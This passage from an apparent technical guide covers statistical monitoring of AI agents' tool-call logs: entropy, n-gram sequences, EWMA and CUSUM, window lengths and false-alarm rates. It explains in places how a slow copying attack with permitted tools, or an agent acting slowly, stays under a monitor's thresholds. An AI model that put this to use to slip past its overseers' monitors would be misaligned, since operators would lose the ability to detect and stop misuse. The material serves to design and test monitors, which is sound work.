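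An agent that repeats one action has an entropy of 0 in any logarithm base, which is below the lower threshold of 0.3. Yet the tutorial's example of normal behaviour is an agent that runs the same search 20 times, once a second. The comments give its risk as "low" and its combined score as about zero. Perhaps the code ignores an entropy of exactly zero, requires more actions before using the measure, or gives it little weight. The comments may also be illustrations rather than real output. Testing the detector with a loop of permitted calls at an ordinary speed would show whether it reacts to such loops.

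A monitor with a lower limit on entropy also needs a minimum number of actions per window, because a minute with a single call has an entropy of 0 too. In the Poisson model, 1.5% of the support agent's minutes contain only one call.

The tutorial's example attack doesn't test the statistics much either. The agent calls a forbidden command tool 50 times, twice a second, and the comments give the risk as high or critical. But checking the list of permitted tools would have caught the first call. A harder test would use a permitted tool, so that only the frequency and entropy signals could detect anything.

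How an operator connects the detector matters as much as its thresholds. In a longer example, which Microsoft describes as production-ready, the program assesses the agent before each task but records the agent's tool calls only after the task ends, so the detector could block the next task but not interrupt the current one. The example also doesn't supply times for the individual calls. If the detector uses the time of recording instead, thirty calls made over ten minutes will appear simultaneous. The example also labels every action "tool_call" and puts the tool's name in a separate field. If the code computes entropy from the label, the result will be 0 whatever the agent does.

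Microsoft's *Agent SRE Governance* (2025), the draft specification for this part of the toolkit, has sections on alerts, incidents and deliberate fault injection but none on the rogue-agent detector. Microsoft's *Agent SRE*, the software's installation page, calls it a public preview. Microsoft says users must review and customize the toolkit's sample configurations before production. For entropy, that means measuring it over the agent's ordinary windows and setting limits around those values. With three permitted tools, the support agent's entropy can't exceed log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, so any higher value means the agent has requested another tool.

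None of the three signals would reveal the address error, even with well-chosen limits, because the agent used permitted tools at its normal rate and in the usual proportions.

### The order of the actions

Counts and entropy also ignore the sequence of calls. Suppose the support agent normally looks up the customer's order, searches the help articles and then replies, over and over. If it reversed these steps, the number and mix of calls would stay the same, but the consecutive pairs "reply, search", "search, lookup" and "lookup, reply" would all be new.

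An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive actions, so these pairs are 2-grams. Forrest and colleagues' method for system calls only checked whether a pair had occurred before. A monitor can also estimate how likely each step is:

P(b after a) = number of times b followed a / number of times anything followed a

Suppose that after looking up an order, the support agent searches the help articles 50% of the time, replies 45% of the time and looks up another order 5% of the time. If each step depends only on the one before, the chance that four more lookups follow the first is 0.05⁴, or about 6 in a million. Someone copying orders through the agent would stand out after five calls, even at the normal rate of six calls a minute.

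The monitor can turn this into a statistic by averaging the surprise, −log₂ P, of the steps in the window. Each repeated lookup has a surprise of 4.3 bits, compared with an average of 1.2 bits for the step after a lookup in normal work. A pair that has never occurred would have a probability of zero and an infinite surprise, so the monitor adds a small number to every count.

The number of possible sequences grows quickly with the number of tools. Three tools can form 27 sequences of three actions, but twenty can form 8,000, and the baseline will be too short to contain most of them. Deng (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Genome*, reduced the problem by sorting actions into four types (exploring, executing, planning and verifying), which leaves 64 possible triples. He then analysed 347 tasks that one agent system had performed over eight days.

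The agent followed an executing step with another executing step 68% of the time and with a verifying step only 2.1% of the time. Deng also looked for three-step sequences associated with failure. Of the 42 tasks containing "plan, explore, plan", 83.3% succeeded, compared with 92.5% of all tasks and about 93.8% of tasks without the pattern. Long exploration was not associated with failure, as tasks with three exploring steps in a row succeeded 94.4% of the time.

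As an alarm, "plan, explore, plan" would perform poorly. Seven of the 42 tasks that contained it failed, so the precision (the share of alarms that are correct) would be 17%, and the alarm would detect only 7 of the 26 failures. The pattern was the only triple with a fall in success that was statistically significant at the 5% level, but with 64 possible triples, a search like this can easily produce one or more such results by chance. Planning also can't be reliably inferred from tool calls, so the labels depend partly on the model marking its own planning steps.

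When Deng applied the method to 2,000 public records from SWE-agent, a system that writes software, the lack of checking and the long runs of exploration appeared again. The planning pattern could not appear, because SWE-agent issues a command at every turn and has no separate planning steps. The study measured whether tasks succeeded, and an agent can succeed at a task it should never have attempted. The results therefore support using sequences to find struggling agents, but they provide little evidence about whether sequences can detect misuse.

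### Small changes that add up

All the statistics so far judge each window separately. If the support agent's rate rises from six calls a minute to nine, an average minute has a z-score of only 1.2, even after the higher rate has lasted an hour. Two older methods, which engineers developed to monitor manufacturing, carry information from one window to the next.

An exponentially weighted average gives the newest value a fixed weight, w, and reduces the influence of each older value a little more at every step:

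E_t = w × x_t + (1 − w) × E_(t−1)

Averaging smooths out random variation, so E has a smaller standard deviation than the original counts. If the counts are independent, E's standard deviation settles at s × √(w / (2 − w)). With w = 0.2, that is a third of s, or 0.82 calls for the support agent. A limit three standard deviations above the mean is then 8.45 for E, compared with 13.3 for a single minute's count.

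The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the excess over normal:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − m − k)

Here m is the normal mean, and k, the slack, is the amount the monitor subtracts at every step. In normal operation the sum tends to fall by k each minute, but the formula stops it from going below zero, so a quiet night can't offset a later rise. A common choice for k is half the change that the operator wants to detect. For a rise from six calls to nine, k would be 1.5.

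The table covers the eight minutes after the support agent's rate increases. E starts at 6 and S at 0, and the alarm limits are 8.45 for E and 10 for S.

| Minute | Calls | z | E | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.8 | 6.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 9 | 1.2 | 6.9 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.4 | 6.9 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 1.6 | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 9 | 1.2 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| 6 | 9 | 1.2 | 8.1 | 7.0 |
| 7 | 8 | 0.8 | 8.1 | 7.5 |
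| 8 | 11 | 2.0 | 8.6 | 11.0 |

Both methods raise an alarm in minute 8, although no single minute reaches a z-score of 2.5. The limits are low to keep the example short, and in normal operation they would cause a few false alarms a day. Higher limits would delay detection.

The slack determines which changes a CUSUM detects quickly. At nine calls a minute the sum grows by 1.5 a minute on average, but at seven it tends to shrink by 0.5, so it reaches the limit only through a run of busy minutes, which usually takes much longer. A smaller slack would detect the smaller rise sooner but also let more random variation accumulate. A rolling baseline can undo the benefit of both methods, because m gradually rises with the counts.

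Microsoft's software applies a weighted average to spending, one of three methods Microsoft lists for finding unusual costs. The others are the z-score and the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the data. Microsoft's tutorial gives an example with ten past tasks costing between 38 and 45 cents and a new one costing $4.50. The new cost is more than 190 standard deviations above the mean, so any of the methods would find it. The past costs vary so little that even a 47-cent task has a z-score of 2.9, and most operators wouldn't want an alert for that.

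A CUSUM can also run in the other direction, to detect the falls that SecureAuth's detectors ignore:

L_t = max(0, L_(t−1) + m − k − x_t)

If the support agent stops making calls, L rises by 4.5 a minute and passes 10 in the third minute. In the Poisson model, the chance that three given minutes in a row contain no calls is about 1 in 66 million. Real agents are often idle between tasks, so the calculation should run only while the agent has work to do.

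Applying the formula to a safeguard may be more useful than applying it to the total number of calls. Suppose the support agent handles 100 conversations a day and normally passes ten of them to a person. After a change to its instructions, it passes on only four. With a slack of three, L rises by three a day and reaches 12 on the fourth day, even if the call rate stays the same.

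## Choosing the length of the window

A longer window can reveal small departures from normal, much as a CUSUM does. The support agent's rise from six calls a minute to nine is hard to notice in any single minute, but over an hour it adds 180 calls to a normal total of 360. But a longer window also dilutes short events and delays the alarm, so the right length depends on which changes the operator wants to detect.

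### How many actions a window must hold

Suppose a window normally contains N calls on average. In the Poisson model, the standard deviation is √N. If the agent's rate rises by a fraction d and stays there, the window gains dN calls, so

z = dN / √N = d√N

and the number of calls needed to reach a given z is

N = (z / d)²

With an alarm limit of 2.5, detecting a 10% rise takes a window of 625 calls, or 104 minutes at the support agent's rate. Detecting a 50% rise takes only 25 calls, or about four minutes. The required window grows with the inverse square of the rise, so detecting a rise half as large takes a window four times as long.

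Short bursts are easier to detect with short windows. Ten extra calls within a few seconds add ten to the count whether the window covers a minute or a day, but the normal variation in the count grows with the length of the window. In the table, the scores for the two lasting rises apply once the higher rate has filled the window.

| Window | Normal number of calls | z of a burst of 10 extra calls | z of a lasting 10% rise | z of a lasting 50% rise |
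|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 6 | 4.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 minutes | 30 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1 hour | 360 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 9.5 |
| 104 minutes | 625 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 4 hours | 1,440 | 0.3 | 3.8 | 19.0 |

No window in the table detects both the burst and the 10% rise. A burst of b extra calls reaches the limit only if N is at most (b / z)², which is 16 calls for a burst of ten. A lasting rise needs N to be at least (z / d)². One window can therefore do both jobs only if

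b × d ≥ z²

With a limit of 2.5 and a burst of ten calls, d has to be at least 62.5%. To detect a smaller d, the operator needs a second window or a different statistic.

The ideal window is as long as the event. If the ten extra calls are spread over two minutes, a one-minute window holds only five of them at a time and gives an average z of 2.0. A two-minute window gives 2.9, and a ten-minute window 1.3. How often the window moves also matters. If the monitor computes a one-minute count only at the end of each minute, a quick burst can be split between two counts, with five extra calls in each. Recomputing the count after every call avoids this.

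#### A shift equal to the limit

The figure of 625 calls is less reassuring than it looks. When a rise brings the average z exactly to 2.5, random variation puts the count below the limit about as often as above it, so the monitor catches the rise in only about half of the windows. To catch it in 90% of them, the window needs

N = ((z + 1.28 × √(1 + d)) / d)²

The formula uses 1.28 because a normally distributed value is greater than its mean minus 1.28 standard deviations 90% of the time. The square root accounts for the slightly larger variation at the higher rate. For the 10% rise, N is about 1,480 calls, or just over four hours.

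If the monitor misses a lasting rise in one window, it has another chance in the next, but an attacker who is slowly copying customer records can keep copying in the meantime. An agent can make roughly z√N extra calls before an alarm, which is 6 for a one-minute window, 47 for an hour and 95 for four hours. The attacker in the earlier example copied 40 extra records an hour and mostly escaped an hourly check, with an average z of 2.1. Over four hours the average z is 4.2, so a four-hour window would probably catch the attacker, but only after about 2.4 hours and 95 records.

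The short window detects fast copying much sooner. An agent that jumps from six calls a minute to thirty makes seven extra calls in about 17 seconds, which is enough to set off the one-minute window's alarm. The four-hour window's alarm would take about four minutes to go off.

### Sudden and gradual changes in practice

This trade-off has some experimental support, though not from agents. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied how to detect when a deployed model starts making more mistakes. At each step, their monitor received one example with a known correct answer and fifteen without. A second model supplied the missing answers, and the monitor used a sliding window to estimate how much weight to give them.

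In a test on image classification, shorter windows gave earlier alarms after an abrupt change, and longer windows did better when the change was gradual. The monitor was fairly robust to the choice, and the researchers settled on 60 steps. These results agree with the derivation but are weak evidence for choosing an agent monitor's window, because the window in this test controlled only the trust in the second model's answers, not how much past behaviour the alarm took into account.

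Zhang and colleagues based their alarm on the average error since monitoring began, which is equivalent to using a window that never drops old data. In a test with a language model, they introduced harder questions at step 200. The true risk passed the permitted level at about step 280, but the alarm came at around step 500. Part of this delay came from a strict guarantee against false alarms, but the average also still included the 200 easier steps. An agent that has behaved well for months would have a far longer record to dilute any new misbehaviour.

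### When normal work varies

The formulas so far assume Poisson variation, and real agents vary more. The operator can measure the difference by dividing an old log into windows of the proposed length, then dividing the variance of their counts by the mean. For a Poisson process this ratio, F, is about 1. For larger values, the window needs F times as many calls:

N = F × (z / d)²

The version of the support agent that worked one minute in five had a mean of six calls a minute and a variance of about 150, so F is 25. If its working minutes come at random, detecting a 10% rise would take about 15,600 calls, or 43 hours. If we count only the minutes when the agent is working, we need 625 calls, which take about 21 working minutes at thirty calls a minute. This would detect a rise in calls per working minute, but not a rise in how often the agent works.

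Some variation doesn't average out at all. Customers may simply have more questions on some afternoons than on others. If the agent's true rate differs between windows by a typical fraction v, then

z = d / √(1/N + v²)

As N grows, z approaches d / v, so with v at 5%, a 10% rise never gets beyond a z of 2, however long the window is. To get a higher z, the operator would have to remove some of the variation, for instance by comparing each afternoon with other afternoons or with similar agents over the same hours. A longer window doesn't average out an error in the baseline either. If the recorded mean is 5% too low, ordinary four-hour windows will have an average z of about 1.9, although the same error is too small to notice in a one-minute window.

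N also includes only the events that the feature counts. Suppose the support agent usually has one refused request an hour. For a doubling of that rate to give a z of 2.5, the window must be long enough to expect 6.25 refusals at the usual rate. That takes 6.25 hours, in which the agent makes about 2,250 calls. The normal approximation is rough with so few refusals, so the operator should calculate the limit from Poisson probabilities instead.

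### Windows for unfamiliar sequences

A monitor that looks for new sequences of calls can also miss them if its window is too short. Suppose the support agent's past log contains "lookup, lookup" and "lookup, reply" many times, but never "lookup, lookup, reply", because the agent always searched the help articles after a second lookup. If "lookup, lookup, reply" now occurs, a monitor with a two-call window finds only familiar pairs. It needs a window of at least three calls to detect the new sequence.

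Tan and Maxion (2002), in *Why 6?*, showed how much the window's length matters for stide, a later version of Forrest and colleagues' system-call method. Stide stores every sequence of a chosen length from normal behaviour, then flags any sequence of that length that isn't in the store. Its developers had found by trial that they needed sequences of at least six calls to detect every attack in their data. Other researchers then also used six, without knowing why it worked.

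Tan and Maxion built an artificial training record of a million events, using eight types of event that mostly repeated in the same order. They then inserted "minimal foreign sequences" into test data, which are sequences that never occurred in training although all their shorter parts did. The inserted sequences were two to nine events long, and the researchers tried windows of two to fifteen events on each, making 112 combinations. Stide found the inserted sequence in every combination where the window was at least as long as the sequence, and in no others.

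A second detector found all the sequences at every window length. It estimated the probability of each event from the ones before it, so it could respond to rare parts of a sequence as well as new ones. However, Tan and Maxion had deliberately made all the inserted sequences from rare parts, so the test doesn't show that this detector would find a new combination of common steps, such as the two lookups and the reply.

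A single recording explained the number six. Of eleven attack recordings for the mail program sendmail, ten contained a minimal foreign sequence of two calls. In the eleventh, the only such sequence was six calls long: fork, connect, close, close, connect, open. Without that recording, a window of two would have been enough, and another research group had found that two worked as well as six on its own data.

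#### Why normal data may not reveal the right length

The best length for stide thus depends on the attack, which an operator usually hasn't seen yet. In *Modeling System Calls for IDS*, Eskin, Lee and Stolfo nevertheless estimated the best length from normal training data and allowed it to vary. One of their two methods used entropy to find the length. They reported marked improvements in detection.

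Tan and Maxion give a reason for caution about using entropy to choose the window length. An earlier proposal was to choose the length at which the preceding calls almost fully predict the next one, which was six or seven for the sendmail data. But when Tan and Maxion measured entropy the same way on 100,000 completely random symbols, it also fell to zero at a length of six. This is probably because most long sequences occur only once in a limited sample, so whatever follows them appears to be the only possibility.

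A very long window isn't a safe choice for monitoring agents, because it can flag harmless sequences. Twenty tools can form 64 million sequences of six calls, so many ordinary tasks will produce one that the monitor has never seen. Tan and Maxion concluded that too long a window would use more computing power but not reduce accuracy. However, their artificial test data contained nothing unfamiliar apart from the inserted sequences, so it could not show how many harmless sequences a long window would flag.

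Even the six-call sequence may have been harmless. Tan and Maxion point out that nobody had shown that the attack caused it, and that a longer training record might have included it. For an agent, the practical choice is to start with windows of two and three calls, which a few weeks of logs can cover reasonably well. The operator can then test longer windows on recordings of the behaviour they want to catch.

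### Clock time or number of actions

The support agent makes about six calls a minute, while a coding agent that acts every 1.5 seconds makes about forty. If both have one request in ten refused, the coding agent accumulates refusals almost seven times as fast. An alert set at three refusals a minute would go off constantly for the coding agent and rarely for the support agent, even though they behave alike.

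*Bistable by Construction* (Modgil, 2026) examines this problem in a monitor with a fading memory. The monitor keeps a score between 0 and 1, called "frustration", which a program calculates from the agent's messages, tool calls and results using eight fixed rules. The name comes from a model of human emotion, but the score does not measure anything inside the agent. Certain events raise the score, and between events it falls back towards 0.1, covering half the remaining distance every 150 seconds. The monitor raises an alarm at every action for which the score is at least 0.7.

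Modgil replayed 20 recorded runs of a coding agent fixing software bugs, each with 25 to 59 actions. The recordings had no usable timestamps, so he inserted the same gap before every action and repeated the replay with gaps from zero to ten minutes. In the table, a run counts as a near-constant alarm if the score stayed above the threshold for at least 90% of the actions after it first crossed.

| Gap between actions | Runs that crossed the threshold | Runs with a near-constant alarm | Median alarms per run |
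|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| 1 second | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| 5 seconds | 19 | 17 | 16 |
| 15 seconds | 14 | 2 | 4 |
| 30 seconds | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 seconds | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 150 seconds or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent did exactly the same things in every row. With gaps of up to one second, the alarm came on and stayed on. At 60 seconds the monitor was nearly silent, with one run still crossing the threshold. (The paper's abstract describes it as silent from that point.)

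#### Why the gap matters so much

If each action raises the score by r on average and the gap is g seconds, the score settles at a distance above its resting value of

r / (1 − 2^(−g/150))

The alarm goes off at a distance of 0.6. Suppose r is 0.03, which is within the range that Modgil measured. With a gap of 1.5 seconds, the formula gives 4.3, so the score rises to its ceiling. With a gap of 60 seconds, it gives 0.12, and the score never gets near the threshold. The score stops reaching the threshold once the gap exceeds about 11 seconds.

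Modgil used the same reasoning to predict a turning point for each run, and the predictions ranged from 5.6 to 13.4 seconds. The observed turning points were of the same order, from just over one second to 30 seconds, but only 8 of the 20 predictions fell within the interval observed for that run. An average per action does not account for events coming in bursts.

A memory with a half-life of 150 seconds behaves roughly like a window of 216 seconds (150 / ln 2). That window holds about 141 actions when the gap between actions is 1.53 seconds, but fewer than four when the gap is a minute. Because the designer set the half-life in seconds, the number of actions in the window depends on how fast the agent acts.

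Modgil timed five debugging runs by a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, to find out how fast a real agent acts. The 65 gaps between actions had a median of 1.53 seconds, and the longest was 15.87 seconds, during a slow set of software tests. When he replayed the original 20 runs with these measured gaps, 19 crossed the threshold once and stayed above it. Slower agents could easily fail to stay above the threshold. An agent that waits several minutes for a person to approve each step would give this monitor almost nothing to add up, though Modgil didn't measure one.

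#### A count-based comparison

Modgil replaced the emotion model with a score that rose by 0.15 whenever an action failed and faded at the same rate as before. The score again produced a constant alarm in all 20 runs with no gap and never reached the threshold with gaps of 60 seconds or more, so the emotion model was not the cause. By contrast, a CUSUM that took one step per action raised its alarms at the same actions whatever the gap.

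That invariance was certain in advance, since the CUSUM's formula doesn't contain time. The invariance also doesn't make the alarms correct. The CUSUM added 1 for each failed action, subtracted a slack of 0.1 at every step and raised an alarm when the total reached 1. If 40% of the actions in a run fail, the total grows by 0.3 per action on average and passes 1 after about four actions. Unless someone resets it, the total then keeps rising, and this monitor too gives a nearly constant alarm. Between 9% and 64% of actions failed in these runs, so a slack of 0.1 was too low for most of them.

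Raising an alarm only when the score crosses the threshold from below reduces repeated alarms. Modgil tested a version that could not raise a second alarm until the score had fallen below 0.5, and it produced at most three alarms per run under all conditions. It still raised no alarms at long gaps, because the score has to cross the threshold at least once. On the one run where people had marked the points at which they would have intervened, none of the triggers that responded to changes in the score reproduced those points, though the people hardly agreed with one another either.

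#### The corrections and the small sample

The experiment began with a mistake in Modgil's earlier paper, *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026). The paper accurately reported near-constant alarms in five runs, but wrongly attributed them to the agents' scores rising faster than they faded. While checking the software, Modgil discovered that it had treated the time between actions as zero, so the scores had never faded.

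Modgil has since corrected three errors in the second paper as well. The first version said that logging software for Claude Code had recorded the gaps, but they came from a simple program running GPT-5.4-mini. It also cited a correlation between the two fading scores as evidence that they behaved alike, but the correlation came entirely from the failure rate that both depended on. Its abstract also claimed that real coding agents in general act fast enough to keep the alarm on.

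The last correction matters most for choosing a window. It cites a companion paper in which a commercial coding agent with more advanced models acted more slowly than the test program and, in its shorter sessions, never pushed the score to its maximum. The models and tasks also differed, so speed may not be the only reason. Modgil also lists a forthcoming survey, *SoK: Clocks, counts, and evidence floors in stateful runtime monitoring of AI agents*, which should cover the subject more broadly.

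The mechanism should apply to other agents because it follows from the arithmetic, but the exact turning points won't, because they come from only 20 runs of one coding system and 65 measured gaps. An operator can check for the mechanism by measuring the gaps between actions in the agent's own log and calculating how many actions the window holds at the slow and fast ends of that range. This requires a log that includes failed calls. Modgil's logging add-on for Claude Code originally missed them because Claude Code reports successes and failures as separate events, and the add-on recorded only the successes.

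#### Which unit suits which feature

Clock time is the right unit when the harm depends on elapsed time. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) includes a rule that raises an alarm when an agent operates the same device three times within six hours. Operations at hours 0, 2 and 5 trigger the alarm, but operations at hours 30, 33 and 40 do not. A window of the last three operations would not distinguish these cases. Another rule allows an agent to export data only if someone has consented within the past 24 hours, regardless of how many actions came in between.

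Measuring the window in actions rather than time is better for the share of refused requests, the mix of tools or the order of calls, because these features describe what the agent does at each step. It also prevents the share of refusals from swinging widely in quiet periods, when a time window might contain only two calls and a single refusal would raise the share to 50%.

Count windows have problems too. If the support agent stops at six in the evening and starts again at nine the next morning, a window of 50 calls mixes the two days for the first eight minutes after it restarts. If the agent stops for good, the window never changes again. The operator also has to define what counts as an action. If a software update begins to log each automatic retry as a separate call, a window of 50 calls will cover less work. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) notes that suitable step limits depend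 on the monitor's observation clock, and that anything that must be recent in physical time needs timestamps.

A monitor can avoid the worst problems of fixed-count and fixed-time windows by combining them. It can use the last 50 calls, discard any that are more than an hour old, and compute a share only if at least 20 remain. It can also measure speed by timing a fixed number of calls. In the Poisson model, the support agent takes 8.3 minutes on average to make 50 calls, with a standard deviation of 1.2 minutes. This method has the same square-root trade-off as counting calls in a fixed time, and it needs a separate timer to detect that the agent has stopped.

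### Running two or three windows together

No single length suits both bursts and slow rises, so many operators will want more than one window. NabaOS keeps counters for the last hour, the last 24 hours and the last seven days, but its two documented alarms for unusual rates use only short periods. One goes off when calls in the current hour exceed three times the hourly average, and the other when an agent has more than ten messages in a minute.

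A fixed ratio is too sensitive for a quiet agent and nearly useless for a busy one, because it doesn't adjust for the number of calls in the window. For an agent that averages one call an hour, four calls are enough to set off the hourly alarm, and in the Poisson model this happens by chance about once every two days. The support agent averages 360 calls an hour and would need more than 1,080 to set it off, which is 38 standard deviations above its average.

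Long windows also need enough storage. NabaOS keeps the times of up to 50,000 calls from the last seven days and, once the list is full, stops adding calls until old entries expire. The support agent makes about 60,000 calls a week, so the list would fill after 5.8 days and then record nothing for more than a day. If the hourly count comes from this list, it would fall to zero while the agent was working normally. Storing one total per minute would avoid the problem, since a week needs 10,080 totals however many calls the agent makes.

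#### A procedure for choosing the lengths

1. Write down the changes that matter, with a size and an acceptable delay for each. For the support agent, these might be a burst of ten extra calls within a minute, a 50% rise within half an hour and a 10% rise within a working day.
2. Calculate a length for each change. For a burst, use the duration of the burst. For a lasting rise, use the formula for catching it 90% of the time, which gives 11 minutes for the 50% rise and just over four hours for the 10% rise.
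3. Divide old logs into windows of those lengths and measure how much the counts vary. Lengthen the windows if F is well above 1. If a change would remain hidden in normal variation at any length, drop it or find a better comparison.
4. Check how many actions each window holds when the agent is at its slowest and fastest, and switch to a count window for features that describe individual steps.
5. Remove any window that duplicates another, and replay the old logs through the rest.

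For the support agent, this leads to windows of one minute, fifteen minutes and four hours, each about sixteen times as long as the one before. An event whose length falls between two windows produces a lower z-score than it would in a window of its own length. If neighbouring windows differ by a factor of m, the z-score falls by a factor of at most m^(1/4). With a factor of 16, it can fall by half, for instance when an event lasts four minutes and the windows are one and sixteen minutes long. With a factor of four, it never falls by more than about 30%, but covering the same range takes five windows instead of three.

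A weighted average can replace a window. With a weight of 0.2 on the newest minute, it varies about as much as a plain nine-minute average, so it can serve as the middle window. A CUSUM needs no fixed length because it effectively starts counting from the last time its total was zero. It is a good replacement for the longest window when the operator knows what size of change to look for.

#### The cost in extra alarms

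Each extra window adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose the support agent works around the clock, its calls follow the Poisson model, and the operator sets a limit of 2.5 standard deviations for all three windows. If the monitor checks each window only when it is complete, the one-minute window produces about 13 false alarms a day. The fifteen-minute window adds 0.8 a day, and the four-hour window adds one about every 24 days. The longer windows add few false alarms because the monitor checks them less often.

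If the monitor checks all three windows every minute, ordinary behaviour exceeds the limit for about 13, 12 and 10 minutes a day, respectively. Alarms from the longer windows arrive in groups, because two four-hour windows that end a minute apart share nearly all their calls. Treating an unbroken run of alarms as one case prevents a single busy morning from creating dozens of cases.

The documentation of glide-py, a statistics library, gives the probability of at least one false alarm in t tests as

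1 − (1 − α)^t

where α is the probability in a single test. This assumes that the tests are independent. With α at 1%, three windows together have a 3% chance of a false alarm. Overlapping windows share some of their calls, so their alarms tend to coincide and the true figure is somewhat lower.

To keep the total at 1%, the operator can give each window a third of it. Under the normal approximation, this raises the limit from 2.33 standard deviations to 2.71. By the formula for N, the window then has to hold (2.71 / 2.33)², or about 1.36, times as many calls for the same lasting rise to reach the limit. An hour-long window would have to be about 80 minutes long.

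## Setting the threshold and counting the false alarms

At a limit of 2.5 standard deviations, or 13 calls, chance alone sets off the support agent's one-minute alarm in 0.88% of minutes, about 13 times a day. A company with 1,000 such agents would get nearly 13,000 false alarms a day, even if every agent behaved perfectly.

An operator using the normal curve would expect nine false alarms a day instead of 13, because the curve puts 0.62% of values more than 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The normal curve is symmetric, but call counts are not, because they can't fall below zero and have no upper limit. High counts are therefore more common than the curve predicts, and the error grows as the threshold rises. At a threshold of 18 calls, the Poisson model predicts one false alarm every 12 days, while the normal curve, even after a correction for whole numbers, predicts one every 17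 months. It is safer to take the false-alarm rate from the Poisson formula or, better, from the agent's own logs.

### Why most alarms are false

The number of false alarms matters most when real misbehaviour is rare. Suppose the company checks each of its 1,000 agents once an hour, which makes 24,000 windows a day. One window in 10,000 is bad, meaning that it contains behaviour the operator would want to stop. The monitor detects 90% of the bad windows and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. Then

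precision = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of bad windows, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Of the 2.4 bad windows a day, the monitor catches about two. It also flags about 240 harmless ones, so its precision is 0.9%. Catching every bad window would raise the precision only to 1.0%. Reducing the false-alarm rate has a much larger effect.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Precision |
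|---|---|---|
| 1% | 240 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 24 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 2.4 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 0.24 | 90% |

For half of the alarms to be true, the rate has to be about 0.009%.

People often overlook how rare an event is when they interpret a test for it, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this to computer security. It considers a small network that produces a million log records a day and has two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true. At 100 false alarms a day, no more than 2% of alarms would be true.

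Axelsson's argument also depends on how people react to false alarms. He thought that a security officer who had time to check every alarm would still learn to ignore them if most were false. Studies in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its signals are false. Axelsson borrowed this figure because nobody had run such experiments in computer security. He also repeated an old observation about burglar alarms, that an intruder should break in during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

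Axelsson's numbers were assumptions, and he acknowledged that one of them, ten records per intrusion, fits anomaly detection less well, because an intruder who uses a stolen account may leave traces in far more. An agent's misbehaviour may likewise last for many windows, which gives a strict monitor several chances to detect it.

A stricter threshold still makes the monitor miss more bad hours. Suppose the support agent makes 20% more calls than usual in a bad hour, 432 instead of 360. An alarm at 406 calls has a false-alarm rate of 0.9% and detects 90% of those hours. To bring the false-alarm rate below 0.009%, the operator has to raise the threshold to 434 calls, and the monitor then detects only 47%. Precision is then about 36%, rather than the 50% it would be if the monitor still detected 90% of bad hours.

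Precision measured on a benchmark is a poor guide to precision in use, because benchmarks contain far more misbehaviour. *StepShield* (2026) reports a precision of about 60% for a language-model judge when 8.1% of cases are bad. With the same 95.4% detection rate and 5.6% false-alarm rate, but only one bad case in 10,000, the judge's precision would be under 0.2%.

### What multiplies the alarms

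A false-alarm rate applies to one check of one feature, but monitors usually make many checks, and checking more features or windows produces more false alarms. If a monitor checks ten independent features once each, and each has a false-alarm rate of 1%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 9.6%. The chance is lower for related features, such as the number of calls and their cost, but it never falls below 1%.

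False alarms add up in the same way when a monitor checks one task repeatedly. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) covers monitors that read a model's internal activity rather than its action log, but the same calculation applies. With a 5% false-alarm rate per check, a harmless task has a 40.1% chance of a false alarm over ten independent checks and a 64.2% chance over twenty. A supplier's 5% figure is therefore of little use to an operator who doesn't know whether it applies per check, per conversation or per day.

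Overlapping windows also produce more false alarms than separate ones. Recomputing the support agent's one-minute count after every call catches bursts better, but it creates more opportunities for the count to cross the threshold by chance. In the Poisson model, the count rises from 12 to 13 about 97 times a day, compared with 13 alarms a day from separate one-minute windows. Many of these crossings come close together. Raising the threshold to 16 calls reduces them to about eight a day.

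Bursty work has a similar effect. Suppose the variance of the support agent's counts is 12, twice its mean of six. Under the negative binomial distribution, a standard model for counts that vary more than Poisson counts do, 4.8% of minutes would have 13 calls or more, causing 69 false alarms a day instead of 13. The operator would have to raise the threshold to 17 to bring that down to about 12. JMP's *Control Limits for G Charts* (2021), part of the documentation for a statistics program, explains how to calculate limits from this distribution.

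### False alarms against delay

Engineers who monitor manufacturing often describe a threshold by its average run length, the average number of checks before an alarm. In normal operation every alarm is false, so for independent checks the average run length is 1 / α, where α is the false-alarm rate per check. *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a guide from the statistics company SigmaXL, gives the usual example of limits three standard deviations either side of the mean, which produce a false alarm about once in 370 readings.

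The wait for a false alarm varies widely. With the alarm set at 13 calls, the support agent's average run length is 113 minutes, but half of the waits are shorter than 79 minutes, and a tenth are 12 minutes or less. Two false alarms within a quarter of an hour are therefore no evidence that the agent has changed.

After a real change, the run length is the detection delay, so the operator wants it to be as short as possible. The table shows the support agent's run lengths with and without a change, using separate one-minute windows. The delays are for a lasting rise from six calls a minute to nine, and for a jump to thirty.

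| Alarm at | Average time to a false alarm | False alarms a day from 1,000 agents | Average delay at 9 calls a minute | Average delay at 30 calls a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 calls | 1.9 hours | 12,700 | 8 minutes | 1 minute |
| 15 calls | 12 hours | 2,000 | 24 minutes | 1 minute |
| 17 calls | 4 days | 250 | 1.5 hours | 1 minute |
| 20 calls | 134 days | 7 | 16 hours | 1 minute |

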